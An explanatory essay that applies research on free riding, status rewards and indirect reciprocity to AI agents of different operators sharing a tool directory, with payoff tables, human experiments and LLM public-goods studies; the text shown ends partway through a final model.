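# Status as a reward for contribution: can reputation sustain collective goods among AI agents without outside enforcement?

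## The free-rider problem among AI agents, and what status and reputation are

The free-rider problem is that groups struggle to produce something that benefits every member when each member can enjoy it without contributing. Social scientists have studied it in trade unions, charities, elections and lobbies. Some sociologists think human groups partly solve it with status, because members who make sacrifices for the group earn respect that makes the sacrifice worthwhile. The same problem can arise among AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a step, carry it out with software tools, check the result and repeat. When agents work for different owners and share resources, no single owner can order all of them to contribute, but a good reputation might give them a reason to do so.

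### Ten agents and a directory of tools

Suppose ten AI agents, each working for a different company, share a directory of software tools. Each entry records whether a tool works and where it fails. To write a reliable entry, an agent has to test the tool, which costs 10 credits in computing time and fees. The entry is worth 3 credits to each of the ten agents, including the tester. The group therefore gains 30 credits from a test that costs 10, but the tester pays the full 10 and gets only 3 back, so it loses 7.

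If every agent can test one tool, an agent ends with 3(*k* + 1) − 10 credits when it and *k* others test, and with 3*k* credits when only the *k* others do.

| Other agents that test | Net credits if this agent tests | Net credits if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 |

In every row, an agent gets 7 more credits by not testing. Each agent therefore prefers that the others do the testing, where "prefers" means only that it works to leave its owner with more credits. But if all ten act on this preference, the directory stays empty and each gets 0 credits instead of the 20 it could have had. Better information would not help, because each agent can already read the table and still has no reason to test.

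Economists study this situation in the laboratory as the public goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the standard payoff to player *i* as

π*ᵢ* = (*e* − *cᵢ*) + α(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)/*N*

where *e* is what the player starts with, *cᵢ* is what it contributes, α is the factor that multiplies the common pot, and *N* is the number of players. Whenever α lies between 1 and *N*, the group does best if everyone contributes everything and each player does best by contributing nothing. The directory is the case α = 3 and *N* = 10, in which a contributed credit returns 0.3 to the giver. A more generous pot does not remove the problem until the return reaches a full credit. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a factor of 5, so that half of each token comes back, and keeping the token still pays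 better.

These payoffs give agents a reason to free-ride, but agents do not always do so. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the game with the same ratios as the directory, using ten language-model agents, ten rounds and a factor of 3. Without any intervention, the agents began by contributing about 55% of their wealth, well above the zero that theory predicts for selfish players, and then contributed less as the rounds went by. The decline was much weaker in groups where agents could see what each of the others had given. Models also differ a great deal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a game in which agents could pay to reward or punish each other, and Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average while o1-mini gave 5.4. Both models are now old, so these results tell us little about current agents, but they show that payoffs alone are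 not enough to predict behaviour.

### Directories that already exist

Two projects launched in 2026 resemble the imaginary directory. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, proposed cq, an open system from Mozilla.ai where any owner's coding agents can share what they have learned, for example that an interface reports success when it has failed. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) described a similar service from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. Agents search that service before they start on a problem, add what they find, and report whether a fix worked.

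Mozilla.ai wrote in its announcement, *cq*, that the more agents share their knowledge, the better all agents get. This is true, but it creates a free-rider problem, because agents that share nothing get better too. Wilson lists as an open risk the question of why a commercial company would contribute to a commons that helps its competitors. He answers that companies already do this with open-source software such as Linux, and compete on what they build on top of it. He concedes that fresh operational knowledge may be different, since some firms will see it as a competitive advantage. Mozilla.ai has not yet tested whether companies will contribute. According to *cq exchange*, all agents can query the public commons for free, but so far only Mozilla.ai can add entries.

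Sharing a fault may take less effort than the example suggests, because a coding agent often discovers one during its own work and then only has to write it up and get it through review. But the agent already knows about the fault, so it gains nothing from the new entry. If it spends 1 credit on the write-up, it ends up 1 credit worse off. This is the same dilemma with smaller numbers, so a smaller reward will be enough to change the agent's decision. Wilson's design reduces the effort of sharing. A single command makes the agent go back over its session and draft possible entries, and the developer only has to approve or dismiss them.

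### Olson's argument

The modern account of the problem comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that, outside small groups and without coercion or some special inducement, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Many social scientists before him had assumed that people with a common interest would act together to further it. His most striking evidence is that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism, a shared culture and the obvious value of law and order.

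A *collective good*, also called a public good, benefits every member of a group, whether or not they helped produce it. Olson counts a good as collective if the group cannot feasibly withhold it from a member who did not pay. Directory entries meet this test as long as all ten agents can read them. If the owners charged for each lookup, the entries would become ordinary goods for sale, and testers could support themselves with the fees. *Free riding* is enjoying a collective good without contributing to it, as an agent does when it reads nine entries and tests nothing.

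Group size matters a lot in Olson's argument. In some groups, one member gains so much from the good that it will pay for it alone. If a single entry were worth 11 credits to one of the ten agents, that agent would test the tool for its own benefit, and the other nine would benefit without contributing. In a very large group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and Olson expects no contributions without outside pressure or a separate reward. Ten agents with equal stakes of 3 credits form what he calls an intermediate group, where the good may or may not be provided and some coordination is necessary. Four agents could agree to test one tool each, and each would come out 2 credits ahead. The agreement is fragile because any one of them would gain 9 credits instead of 2 by dropping out while the other three kept to it.

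Olson adds in a footnote that a group can change how noticeable contributions are, for example by publishing who gave and who did not. He doubted that groups had ever done much more than improve information in this way. Improving information may achieve quite a lot among software agents, since their actions can leave a log.

### Rewards, and who pays for them

Olson's remedy is the *selective incentive*, a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. It has to be large enough to change the decision, which in the directory means more than 7 credits. A tester that receives 8 credits ends up 1 credit better off than if it had not tested the tool. A fine of 8 credits for not testing would have the same effect on the agent's choice.

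The reward can be social as well as monetary. Olson observed that people also want prestige, respect and friendship, and he counted social status as a selective incentive because a group can give it to one member and deny it to another. He thought it worked mainly in small groups whose members know each other. A farmer does not lose face with thousands of other farmers he has never met, so their opinion does little to make him restrict his output to help raise the price. Large groups could use social rewards only if they were federations of small ones.

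Someone has to supply the incentive, however. The sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980) that this raises the original problem again, because whoever pays for a selective incentive is providing a public good. An agent that pays the 8-credit reward alone gets an entry worth 3 credits, so it loses 5. If the nine non-testers split the reward equally, each pays about 0.9 credits for an entry worth 3. But an agent that leaves the other eight to pay still gets the entry. *Second-order free riding* means leaving to others the costly work of rewarding contributors or penalising free riders.

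A group can try to reward the people who get others to contribute. In Oliver's example, the organisers of a workplace charity drive give business leaders lunches and printed thanks so that they will press their employees to give. But someone then has to pay for these rewards. Status may avoid this problem because thinking well of someone takes almost no effort, which is a large part of its appeal as a solution.

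### Status and reputation

In everyday speech the two words overlap. They need separating here, because an AI agent could easily have one without the other.

*Status* is a member's relative standing in a group, based on prestige, honour and deference. This definition follows the sociologist Robb Willer's *A Status Theory of Collective Action*, which argues that contributors earn status by showing that they care about the group. Willer assumes that people want status partly for its material advantages and partly because they value what others think of them. He cites experiments in which participants gave up profit to gain status. Because status is relative, the ten agents could not all rank above one another even if they all tested tools diligently.

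*Reputation* is what others believe or have recorded about an agent's past conduct, whether or not the agent cares about it. In Wilson's proposal, an agent's reputation score rises when other agents independently confirm that its entry solved their problem, even if the agent doesn't want a high score. An agent is in *good standing* when its reputation is good enough that others will help it, choose it or defer to it. Unlike high rank, all ten agents could have good standing at once.

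So a reputation may be worth having, for an agent, only for what it brings. A human tester may find admiration alone rewarding. If an agent's only aim is to save its owner credits, admiration is worth nothing to it, and its reputation is valuable only when other agents act on it, for instance by sending it paid work. An agent might also value approval because of its training or instructions, but we can't assume this as we more or less can with people.

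### Operators, shared deployments and outside enforcement

An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an AI agent and bears its costs. In the directory, the 10 credits come out of the operator's budget. Penalties also fall on the operator because, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an AI system cannot itself be sanctioned or held answerable for what it does.

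A *shared deployment* is a setting in which agents of several operators use and depend on the same resources. Having several operators is essential, because a single company running all ten agents would pay 10 credits for each test and collect 30, so it would simply instruct them to test. Reid and colleagues distinguish this single-company case from two others, both of which can be shared deployments. In what they call federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on or that a platform has set. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Shared deployments are still new, and the industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, even inside a single company.

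*External enforcement* means rewards, penalties or binding agreements imposed by a party outside the group of agents. Examples are a platform that suspends agents for never testing and a contract in which the ten operators bind themselves to one test a month. When one agent refuses to help another because the other has never tested anything, the enforcement comes from within the group. A host that only keeps a public log of tests is a borderline case. It supports the group without enforcing anything, as long as it attaches no reward or penalty to the log, but real systems offer many degrees of such support.

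Without external enforcement, a status reward needs four things in order to work:

1. Someone records contributions. If the directory does not show who tested what, a tester looks the same as a free rider.
2. Others respond to the record. A list of testers that no agent consults changes nothing.
3. The contributor values the response. Praise will do for many people, but an agent that counts only credits needs help or business.
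4. The value exceeds the cost. In the directory the response has to be worth more than 7 credits to the tester, perhaps spread over many later dealings.

Human groups can come closer to taking the third requirement for granted than the other two, and the existing directories partly avoid it by keeping people involved. As InfoQ reported, Stack Overflow ties every agent's contribution to a human account and to the site's existing reputation system. Wilson likewise places accountability with the organisations that deploy the agents and the people in them. In both designs, credit for a good entry can reach a person who may enjoy it.

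## How human groups reward contributors with status

In *Groups Reward Individual Sacrifice* (2009), Willer presented his status theory of collective action along with four laboratory experiments. The theory explains how contributors earn respect, what that respect brings them, and why receiving it leads them to contribute more.

### From sacrifice to status

Willer confines the theory to collective goods that every member values and that nobody can produce without bearing a cost. The tool directory qualifies if all ten agents want reliable entries. Within those limits he makes five claims:

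1. The more a contribution seems to cost the contributor and to benefit the group, the more the others credit the contributor with *group motivation*, which is how much a member values the group's interests relative to their own.
2. The more group motivation the others see in a member, the higher that member's status.
3. The higher a member's status, the more the others cooperate with them, give way to their influence and offer them valuable gifts.
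4. The more status a member receives for past contributions, the more their actual group motivation grows. They also identify more with the group and see it as more united.
5. The greater a member's actual group motivation, the more they contribute.

New contributions then earn new status, and Willer calls this a virtuous cycle. He adds that researchers still have to determine its long-run effects.

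To earn status, a contributor needs to show both that they made a sacrifice and that the group benefited. Neither a gift that requires no sacrifice nor a painful sacrifice that helps nobody gives others reason to think that the giver cares about the group. People judge the benefit by the amount given, and the sacrifice by the share of what the giver could have given. Suppose two workers each put $50 into a strike fund, one with $100 to spare and the other with $1,000. The fund gains the same from both, but the poorer worker has given up half of what she had to spare and should earn more respect for it. The reward also grows with the difficulty of the task. If each further week on strike hurts more, staying out shows more devotion and earns more respect, whereas a fixed cash payment would make up for less and less of the hardship.

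People tend not to believe others who merely say they care about the group. In an unpublished study, Willer asked participants how far they would trust a person who claimed to have various traits, including rudeness, dishonesty, intelligence and generosity. They were least willing to believe the claims of generosity. A sacrifice is better evidence because someone who cares little about the group will seldom make one. Biologists and economists call this *costly signalling*, and their usual example is the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Willer thinks generosity mainly signals concern for the group, whereas earlier writers had mostly treated it as a signal of strength, skill or wealth.

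Competence alone may not be enough to earn status. Willer drew on experiments from 1978 and 1982 in which the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway studied people with low initial status, such as women in mostly male groups. Those who made good suggestions and presented themselves as keen to help the group could gain status, while equally capable women who made no such effort did not.

### How others treat a contributor

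Willer's *Dissertation abstract* (2007) outlines the four experiments, including Study 1, in which people played a public goods game in groups of six and then rated one another. They saw higher contributors as more group-motivated and gave them higher status. They also let them have more influence in a later task, cooperated with them more, and gave them more money in a dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say.

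These players had all profited from the high contributors, so they may only have been reciprocating. Study 2 ruled this out with observers who had watched the game but gained nothing from it. The observers still gave high contributors more status, more cooperation and larger gifts. Their cooperation could be self-interested, since a generous partner is less likely to exploit them. The gifts are harder to explain that way, because the recipient in a dictator game cannot reciprocate.

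Study 2 also creates a small problem for the theory, because Willer defines status as standing within a group and here outsiders granted it. He thinks the same thing happens when people who live far from a hurricane admire those who gave to the victims, and he accepts that the definition may have to change.

Study 3 separated the size of a contribution from the sacrifice it required. Two contributors gave the same amount, but for one of them it was a larger share of what they had. Participants rated that person as more group-motivated and higher in status. The benefit can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both cases. Admiration for wealth doesn't explain it either, because the person with more money left over was rated lower.

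*The Selfish Hero* reports a test with pain in place of money. In each of 24 groups of three, one member was secretly working for the researchers. The group could succeed only if someone endured pain and inconvenience, and this member volunteered. The other two judged the volunteer's task harder than their own and gave the volunteer more money and higher status. Because the sacrifice was also essential to the group's success, the experiment, unlike Study 3, can't separate the effect of the sacrifice from the effect of its benefit to the group. But it suggests that the pattern isn't limited to games about money.

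### Giving in public

Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, compared public with private giving among 66 students in groups of three. Each student had 100 pence. The experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed and split it three ways, so a player got back two thirds of a penny for every penny they gave. The players then rated one another and played a second round, but only half the groups first saw what each member had given.

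When giving was public, players who gave more tended to have higher status. The correlation was 0.60 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and players chose the highest contributor as leader 82% of the time. When giving was private, the correlation was not significant, and the highest contributor became leader 36% of the time, about what chance would produce in a group of three. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because players in the private groups couldn't tell who had given the most.

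After the first round, average contributions rose from 59 to 68 pence in the public groups but stayed at 57 in the private groups. The students may have hoped for status, but they may also have been afraid of looking mean, and the experiment can't separate these motives.

In their second study, Hardy and Van Vugt had 150 students share pots of 500 pence, again in groups of three. Each student could take any amount, but if the three together took more than the pot contained, they all got nothing. Generosity meant taking little. The students then rated one another on scales from 1 to 7.

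| Member of the group | Average status | Average preference for them as a future partner |
|---|---|---|
| Took least | 5.18 | 5.77 |
| Took the middle amount | 4.61 | 4.93 |
| Took most | 3.87 | 3.21 |

The member who took least earned 147 pence on average, compared with 208 for the others. Being a popular partner might later make up for the lower earnings, but Hardy and Van Vugt did not measure this. The stakes were also low because only the ten highest earners received any money, so most of the students were giving up no more than a chance of a few pounds.

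Hardy and Van Vugt call this *competitive altruism*. People look for generous partners, so those who appear more generous than their rivals have an advantage. They cite a community in Micronesia where men sometimes fish by torchlight although other methods are more efficient. Torch fishing is difficult and easy to see, so men can use it to display their skill and willingness to work. If that interpretation is right, competition for status can lead people to choose impressive work over useful work.

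Publicity can also make a gift weaker evidence of generosity. Willer notes that people admire a donor more when the donor meant to stay anonymous, because such a donor was evidently not seeking praise. The gifts people would admire most therefore earn little status, because almost nobody knows about them. Willer once suggested an online database of Americans' charitable donations to encourage giving, but he foresaw that donors might start giving to charities outside it to show purer motives.

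Willer also predicts that people will value status more when the audience is large, when they like its members, and when they expect to deal with them again. He advises volunteer organisers to let volunteers work alongside similar people whom they will meet again. Unions do something like this when they hold regular meetings where members report what they did that week.

### What status does to the contributor

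Studies 1 to 3 show that groups admire people who make sacrifices. The virtuous cycle also depends on admired people going on to make more sacrifices, which those studies do not show. In Study 4, contributors who learned that the rest of the group respected them highly then contributed more than those who had not received such feedback. They also identified more with the group and saw it as more united. Willer's analysis traced the extra giving to a rise in how much people said they wanted to help the group.

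This result has two possible explanations. People may calculate, weighing the respect they expect for contributing, and its benefits, against what they would give up, as they would with any other selective incentive. Or they may learn through reinforcement. In that case, they first give for some other reason, such as sympathy or belief in the cause, and the group responds with respect. The experience makes them care more about the group, so they give again without having the reward in mind.

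Willer favours reinforcement, although he accepts that calculation may explain a good deal. He objects mainly that calculation makes all generosity a pretence. People donate anonymously, tip in foreign cities they will never revisit, and research charities to make sure their money does some good. But they also give more when others are watching, and universities attract larger gifts by putting donors' names on buildings. Reinforcement can explain both patterns, because someone who has learned to care through past approval can be sincere and still respond to rewards.

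Willer also discusses an explanation from the economist Robert Frank, who argued that sincerely generous people found better mates and partners, so evolution favoured them. Both accounts have the advantage that people can be generous without knowing that rewards made them so.

Willer's examples are good evidence that people don't act only out of calculation, but weaker evidence that status taught them to be generous, since upbringing or evolution could have done that. Study 4 doesn't settle the matter, because a woman who hears that her group respects her for giving also learns that the group notices and rewards it, which a calculating person would want to know. She may say that she now cares more about the group, which points towards reinforcement, but she could easily say this without meaning it. A better test would be to praise people and then let them give where nobody could see.

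People's motives for contributing matter most when the status rewards stop. Those who contributed only for the rewards would quit as soon as they noticed, while those who had come to care about the group would presumably continue, at least for a while.

In their third study, Hardy and Van Vugt told 57 students that they were playing in groups of four, though a computer had fixed the other players' moves in advance. They randomly assigned some students the higher-status position of group coordinator. Coordinators invested their money in the group 81% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary members, and the gap was clearest in the last rounds. Because the position was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by more generous people becoming coordinators. But the coordinators had not earned their status by contributing, and they may have thought that the role required them to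 set an example. Hardy and Van Vugt suggest that people in high positions give in order to keep their positions, which sounds more like calculation than reinforcement.

### Awards on Wikipedia

Researchers can test status rewards outside the laboratory on Wikipedia, a collective good that volunteers produce, mostly under pseudonyms, with a record of every edit. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, worked with experienced editors of the German-language Wikipedia to create an award for newcomers. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she screened out vandals, advertisers and other unsuitable accounts, then picked 150 of the remaining newcomers at random. Those chosen received a small picture and a message on their personal discussion pages, and their names went on a public list. The message said that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that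 month.

The study covered 4,007 people. In the month after the award, 42% of recipients made at least one edit, compared with 35% of the newcomers without one. Recipients remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. Gallus chose them at random, so they had been no more productive than the others beforehand, and the award must have made the difference. It came with no money, and it could hardly help anyone's career, since only the recipient knew who was behind the pseudonym. Shame is also an unlikely explanation, because those who missed out were not named anywhere.

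Recipients were also more willing to take on tedious coordination and maintenance work. Editors are more likely to do this work when they feel part of the community, so the result fits Willer's claim that status strengthens identification with the group. But recipients may also have been working toward the two- and three-star awards that winners could go on to receive. The award also showed newcomers that somebody had noticed their work, which may be encouraging whether or not it raises their rank. More than half of the recipients still made no edits in the following month.

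Praise seems to have a stronger effect on people who are already committed. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave "barnstars", informal awards for editing, to some of the most productive 1% of Wikipedia's contributors. Compared with a control group, the recipients became 60% more productive and were six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other editors.

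Some of those later awards presumably recognised the extra work. But the chance of recognition rose far more than output did, so the first barnstar may have attracted others. If so, two editors who have contributed equally can end up with quite different status because one happened to get an early award. That would weaken the incentive to contribute, since status would be a less reliable sign of who had contributed.

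High standing doesn't always lead to more effort, either. Gallus cites a 2010 field experiment by Chen and colleagues in another online community as evidence that people who learn they contribute more than average may cut back, perhaps because they feel they have done enough. If a comparison comes without any honour, contributors may learn only how much less would be acceptable.

### When the reward is rank

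Because status is relative, a group can contribute much more without anyone's status rising. If six members contribute 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 tokens, and each gives 5 more in the next round, the total rises by 30 tokens but everyone keeps the same rank. Willer accepts this, and expects very generous groups to have about the same spread of status as stingy ones.

Members have to keep contributing to keep their status, which helps the group. People want material goods less as they gain more of them, but Willer knows of no evidence that the same is true of status. But if status makes people care more about the group, low contributors, who get little of it, should care less and give less next time. Willer infers that a group may gradually split into contributors and free riders, though he warns against drawing firm conclusions about whole groups from a theory about individuals.

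Some low-ranking members may leave, which moves the remaining members closer to the bottom. Willer suggests that those who remain may then contribute more to regain their old positions. He also expects young or informal groups to do well, because their ranks are still open. Where ranks are rigid or very far apart, members who see no chance of rising may stop trying, a problem that companies address by promising promotion.

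Simpson, Willer and Ridgeway (2012) argue in *Status Hierarchies and the Organization of Collective Action* that an established hierarchy can still help a group produce more by coordinating how much members contribute and when. They reviewed existing evidence for two of their three predictions and ran only a preliminary test of the other.

Competition for rank also gives members a reason to discourage one another's generosity. In *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006), the sociologist James Kitts simulated groups that reward contributors. In some simulations members' rewards were independent, and in others each reward came at another member's expense. Under some conditions the rewards led to social norms against contributing. An everyday example would be workers who shun a colleague for making them look lazy. Kitts also found many conditions in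 which norms supported the collective good, so rivalry doesn't always have this effect.

Herrmann and colleagues (2008) compared public goods games across countries and found that low contributors sometimes punished high ones. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) note in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* that this *antisocial punishment* was rare among participants from the United States and Britain but common in countries such as Greece and Oman. Some of it may be revenge by free riders for earlier punishment, and some may be resentment of people who raise the standard for everyone else.

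Rand and colleagues found some of the same behavior among students in Boston. When players could punish but not reward, those who gave more than their group's average were more likely to be punished than those who gave the average, as were those who gave less. Willer's claim that sacrifice earns respect may therefore hold better in some societies than in others, and standing out may be risky even where the claim generally holds.

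### Rewards that everyone can earn

Unlike rank, material rewards don't have to be scarce. Rand and colleagues tested them in a public goods game with 192 people, who played 50 rounds in groups of four without knowing when the game would end. Each player received 20 units a round, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each of the four members. Some groups played only this game. In the others, players saw what each member had contributed and could then respond to each one. Depending on the group, they could pay 4 units to give someone 12, pay 4 to take 12 away, or do either.

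Contributions fell over time in the groups that played only the basic game and stayed high in the rest. Rewards sustained contributions as well as punishments did, and left the players with more money. Part of the difference in money comes from the rules, since each reward adds 8 units to the group's total wealth and each punishment destroys 16. When players had both options, groups that were more willing to reward average or above-average contributors also contributed more. Their willingness to punish low contributors made no clear difference to contributions.

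Rewards could be so effective because losing two of them outweighs the gain from free riding. A player who keeps all 20 units instead of contributing them gains 12, but one other player can cancel that gain by withholding a reward in response. If two do so, the free rider is 12 units worse off. Players did make their rewards depend on contributions. In the groups that could only reward, members were more likely to reward than to ignore someone only if that person had contributed at least 16 of the 20 units.

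Contributions reached the full amount in eight of these eleven groups, so most groups did not have a lasting split between contributors and free riders, perhaps because a player could reward all three of the others at once.

This experiment shows that rewards from other members can sustain a collective good, but the rewards were money, so it doesn't show that respect alone would do so. The players also had a selfish reason to reward each other, since two who did so every round each gained 8 units from it. They could also recognise one another from round to round, which seems important because rewards were largely ineffective in earlier experiments that reshuffled players' identities. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (2022) offers an explanation based on a mathematical model, in which rewards work best as a public signal that persuades future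 partners to cooperate. Players who give rewards anonymously can't build a reputation for rewarding cooperation, so they have less reason to give them.

Mutual rewards can even keep people contributing to inefficient public goods, which cost a group more than they return. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (2020) describes two experiments in which people contributed more to such goods when they had fixed identities and could reward each other. In the second experiment they did so even though they understood that the good was inefficient, apparently because contributing led to an exchange of rewards later. This fits poorly with Willer's theory, in which a sacrifice earns credit only if it seems to help the group.

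## When a good reputation is worth what it costs

An agent that values only credits will contribute to a collective good if the reputation it earns brings in more than the contribution costs. Game theorists have worked out when a reputation can bring in enough, mostly by studying a game in which players help one another in pairs. A group can link a collective good to that game by helping only those who contribute to the good.

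### Helping strangers

In the *repeated donation game*, one player in each pair is the giver and can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. If the giver refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. The players then move on to new partners. Suppose a favour, such as checking another agent's code, costs 2 credits to do and is worth 5 to the agent that receives it. An agent that does one favour and receives one gains 3 credits, but it would gain more by receiving favours and never doing any.

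*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the same two players never meet twice, so a receiver can't return the favour. The only reason to help is that later partners may treat the giver better for it. This is *indirect reciprocity*, or helping those who have helped others, not only those who have helped you.

Suppose that everyone can see everyone's past, and that players help anyone who has never refused a favour and nobody who has. Players alternate between giving and receiving. Let *d* be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round, since a credit that arrives 80% of the time is worth 0.8 credits on average. A giver who keeps helping pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* in the round after that, and so on:

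−*c* + *db* − *d*²*c* + *d*³*b* − … = (*db* − *c*)/(1 − *d*²)

A giver who refuses pays nothing now and receives nothing later, so its total is 0. Helping is therefore worthwhile if *db* is at least *c*, which means *d* must be at least *c*/*b*. For the favours above, *c*/*b* is 0.4. A helper can expect to gain about 5.6 credits if *d* is 0.8 and to lose about half a credit if *d* is 0.3.

In practice, players don't always know how others have behaved. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied players who help unless they know that the receiver refused someone last time. If the helper loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*, such players can persist against players who never help only if the chance of knowing the receiver's last act is greater than *c*/*b*. The game also has to last long enough. When *c*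 is 2 and *b* is 5, it must last more than about 2.3 rounds on average if players always know each other's last act, and more than 9 rounds if they know it half the time.

Reputation has more difficulty sustaining cooperation in large groups. In one set of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten players saw each act, whatever the size of the group. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

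### Known endings and universal refusal

Cooperation unravels if the players know which round is the last. In that round a good reputation has no further use, so the giver refuses. Everyone can foresee this, which means that a good reputation is also useless in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. Zhu and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium of such a game is for everyone to refuse every time, even if all acts are public. (An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.)

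Researchers usually avoid this problem by making the last round unpredictable. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of getting language-model agents to cooperate, uses a weighted coin flip after each round to decide whether to play another. A shared deployment with a published closing date would lack this protection. So would an agent that knows when its operator will retire it, because its reputation loses its value on that date even if the other agents carry on.

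An uncertain end makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If nobody helps, a good record brings no help, and an agent that grants a favour loses 2 credits. Universal refusal is therefore also an equilibrium, however much the players care about the future. Nowak and Sigmund found that conditional helpers have to make up some minimum share of the population before they do better than players who never help. A new deployment may need some agents that help before helping clearly benefits them.

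### Tying a collective good to mutual help

The donation game involves only private favours. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), Panchanathan and Boyd added a collective good. Their model has two stages:

1. Each of *n* group members decides once whether to pay a cost *C* for something that benefits the others.
2. The group then plays a mutual aid game. In each period one random member is in need, and each of the others can pay *c* to give that member *b*. Another period follows with probability *d*.

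A member who does not contribute in the first stage is in bad standing for life. The strategy that interests Panchanathan and Boyd is the *Shunner*, who contributes and then helps only members in good standing. Shunners sometimes fail to help by accident, with probability *e*, and lose their good standing until they next help someone. If nearly everyone is a Shunner, players who neither contribute nor help do worse than the rest as long as

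((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *d*)) × (*b* − *c*)(1 − *de*) > *C*

The left side is roughly what a member can expect to gain from mutual aid over its lifetime. In one of the paper's examples, the group has 100 members, giving aid lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, accidents happen 5% of the time, and mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average. The left side comes to about 17.9, well above the contribution of 5.

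This arrangement also avoids second-order free riding. A Shunner who refuses to help a free rider keeps both *c* and its good standing, so it is better off for punishing. A member who contributes but then helps everyone does slightly worse than the Shunners, because it also gives up *c* to help those in bad standing. In models where punishing lowers the punisher's payoff, accidental failures make things worse for punishers by creating more people to punish. Here they give Shunners an advantage over indiscriminate helpers. Each refusal leaves the group as a whole worse off by the difference between *b* and *c*.

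The condition does not include the benefit of the collective good. A group could therefore use the same threat to make its members do something useless or harmful, as long as they would lose more by being excluded than by complying. For example, ten agents could in principle make each other test tools that nobody uses.

Panchanathan and Boyd's model is less helpful on how such an arrangement starts. Suppose a group already exchanges favours but ignores who contributes to the collective good. A few Shunners arrive and refuse to help non-contributors. The others see nothing wrong with not contributing, so they take these refusals for selfishness and stop helping the Shunners. The Shunners then lose most of the benefits of mutual aid, and they lose more the longer mutual aid lasts. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that groups might overcome this problem through chance, deliberate calculation or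 imitation of more successful groups. This may be easier for software agents than for people, because several operators could install the same rule on the same day.

### An experiment with both games

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck tested this link with people in an experiment published in 2002, which also forms a chapter of Semmann's thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003). They put 114 first-year students into 19 groups of six. In the public goods rounds, each student chose whether to pay DM 2.50 into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. Contributors got back about DM 0.83 of their own payment, a loss of about DM 1.67. In the donation rounds, a student could pay DM 2.50 to give another student DM 4. Everyone played under a pseudonym, and before each donation decision a screen showed what the receiver had done in both kinds of round.

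Ten groups alternated between public goods and donation games for 16 rounds, and their contributions to the pot showed no significant decline. The other nine groups played eight public goods rounds in a row before any donation rounds, and their contributions fell steeply. The alternating groups also earned more from the public goods rounds. Students who had just refused to contribute were more likely to be turned down when they needed a donation.

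The nine groups knew they would play both games, and players who contributed less tended to get less help later. But the help came only after eight rounds, which was apparently too distant or uncertain to keep them contributing.

All groups finished with four public goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of the groups that no more donation rounds would follow. Contributions fell in those groups but held up in the others. This fits the theory well, although the students who knew their reputations no longer mattered did not all stop contributing at once.

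Perhaps switching between two games had simply confused people into cooperating. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, addressed this by varying whether a player's identity carried over from one game to the other. Each of 120 students had two pseudonyms, and later donors could see only what a student had done under one of them. Semmann gives the rates at which students contributed in the main part of the experiment:

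| Order of play | Under the visible name | Under the hidden name |
|---|---|---|
| Visible name first | 63.0% | 43.7% |
| Hidden name first | 66.0% | 48.2% |

Reputation made a difference of 18 to 19 percentage points. The students still contributed quite often when failing to contribute could not hurt their reputation, so they evidently had other motives too. An agent that counts only credits would not share those motives.

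In another experiment in Semmann's thesis, 228 students played public goods rounds in one group and donation rounds in a partly different one. They rewarded contributors from the other public goods group about as readily as contributors from their own, although they had gained nothing from those contributions. In deployments where agents deal with many different groups, agents that never use the tool directory might therefore help reward those that maintain it, if they can see the record.

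### What good standing must be worth in the tool directory

Each test in the directory leaves the tester 7 credits worse off. Suppose the agents play many rounds and each can test one tool per round. Each round, an agent in good standing receives benefits from the others worth *s* credits more than it spends on helping them. If every agent gets a favour worth 12 credits each round and does one that costs 2, then *s* is 10.

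Let *d* be the chance of another round, and let *q* be the chance that the others notice when an agent skips its test. An agent caught skipping permanently loses its good standing and can't return under a new name. The entries written by others are worth the same to an agent whether it tests or not, so they don't affect the comparison.

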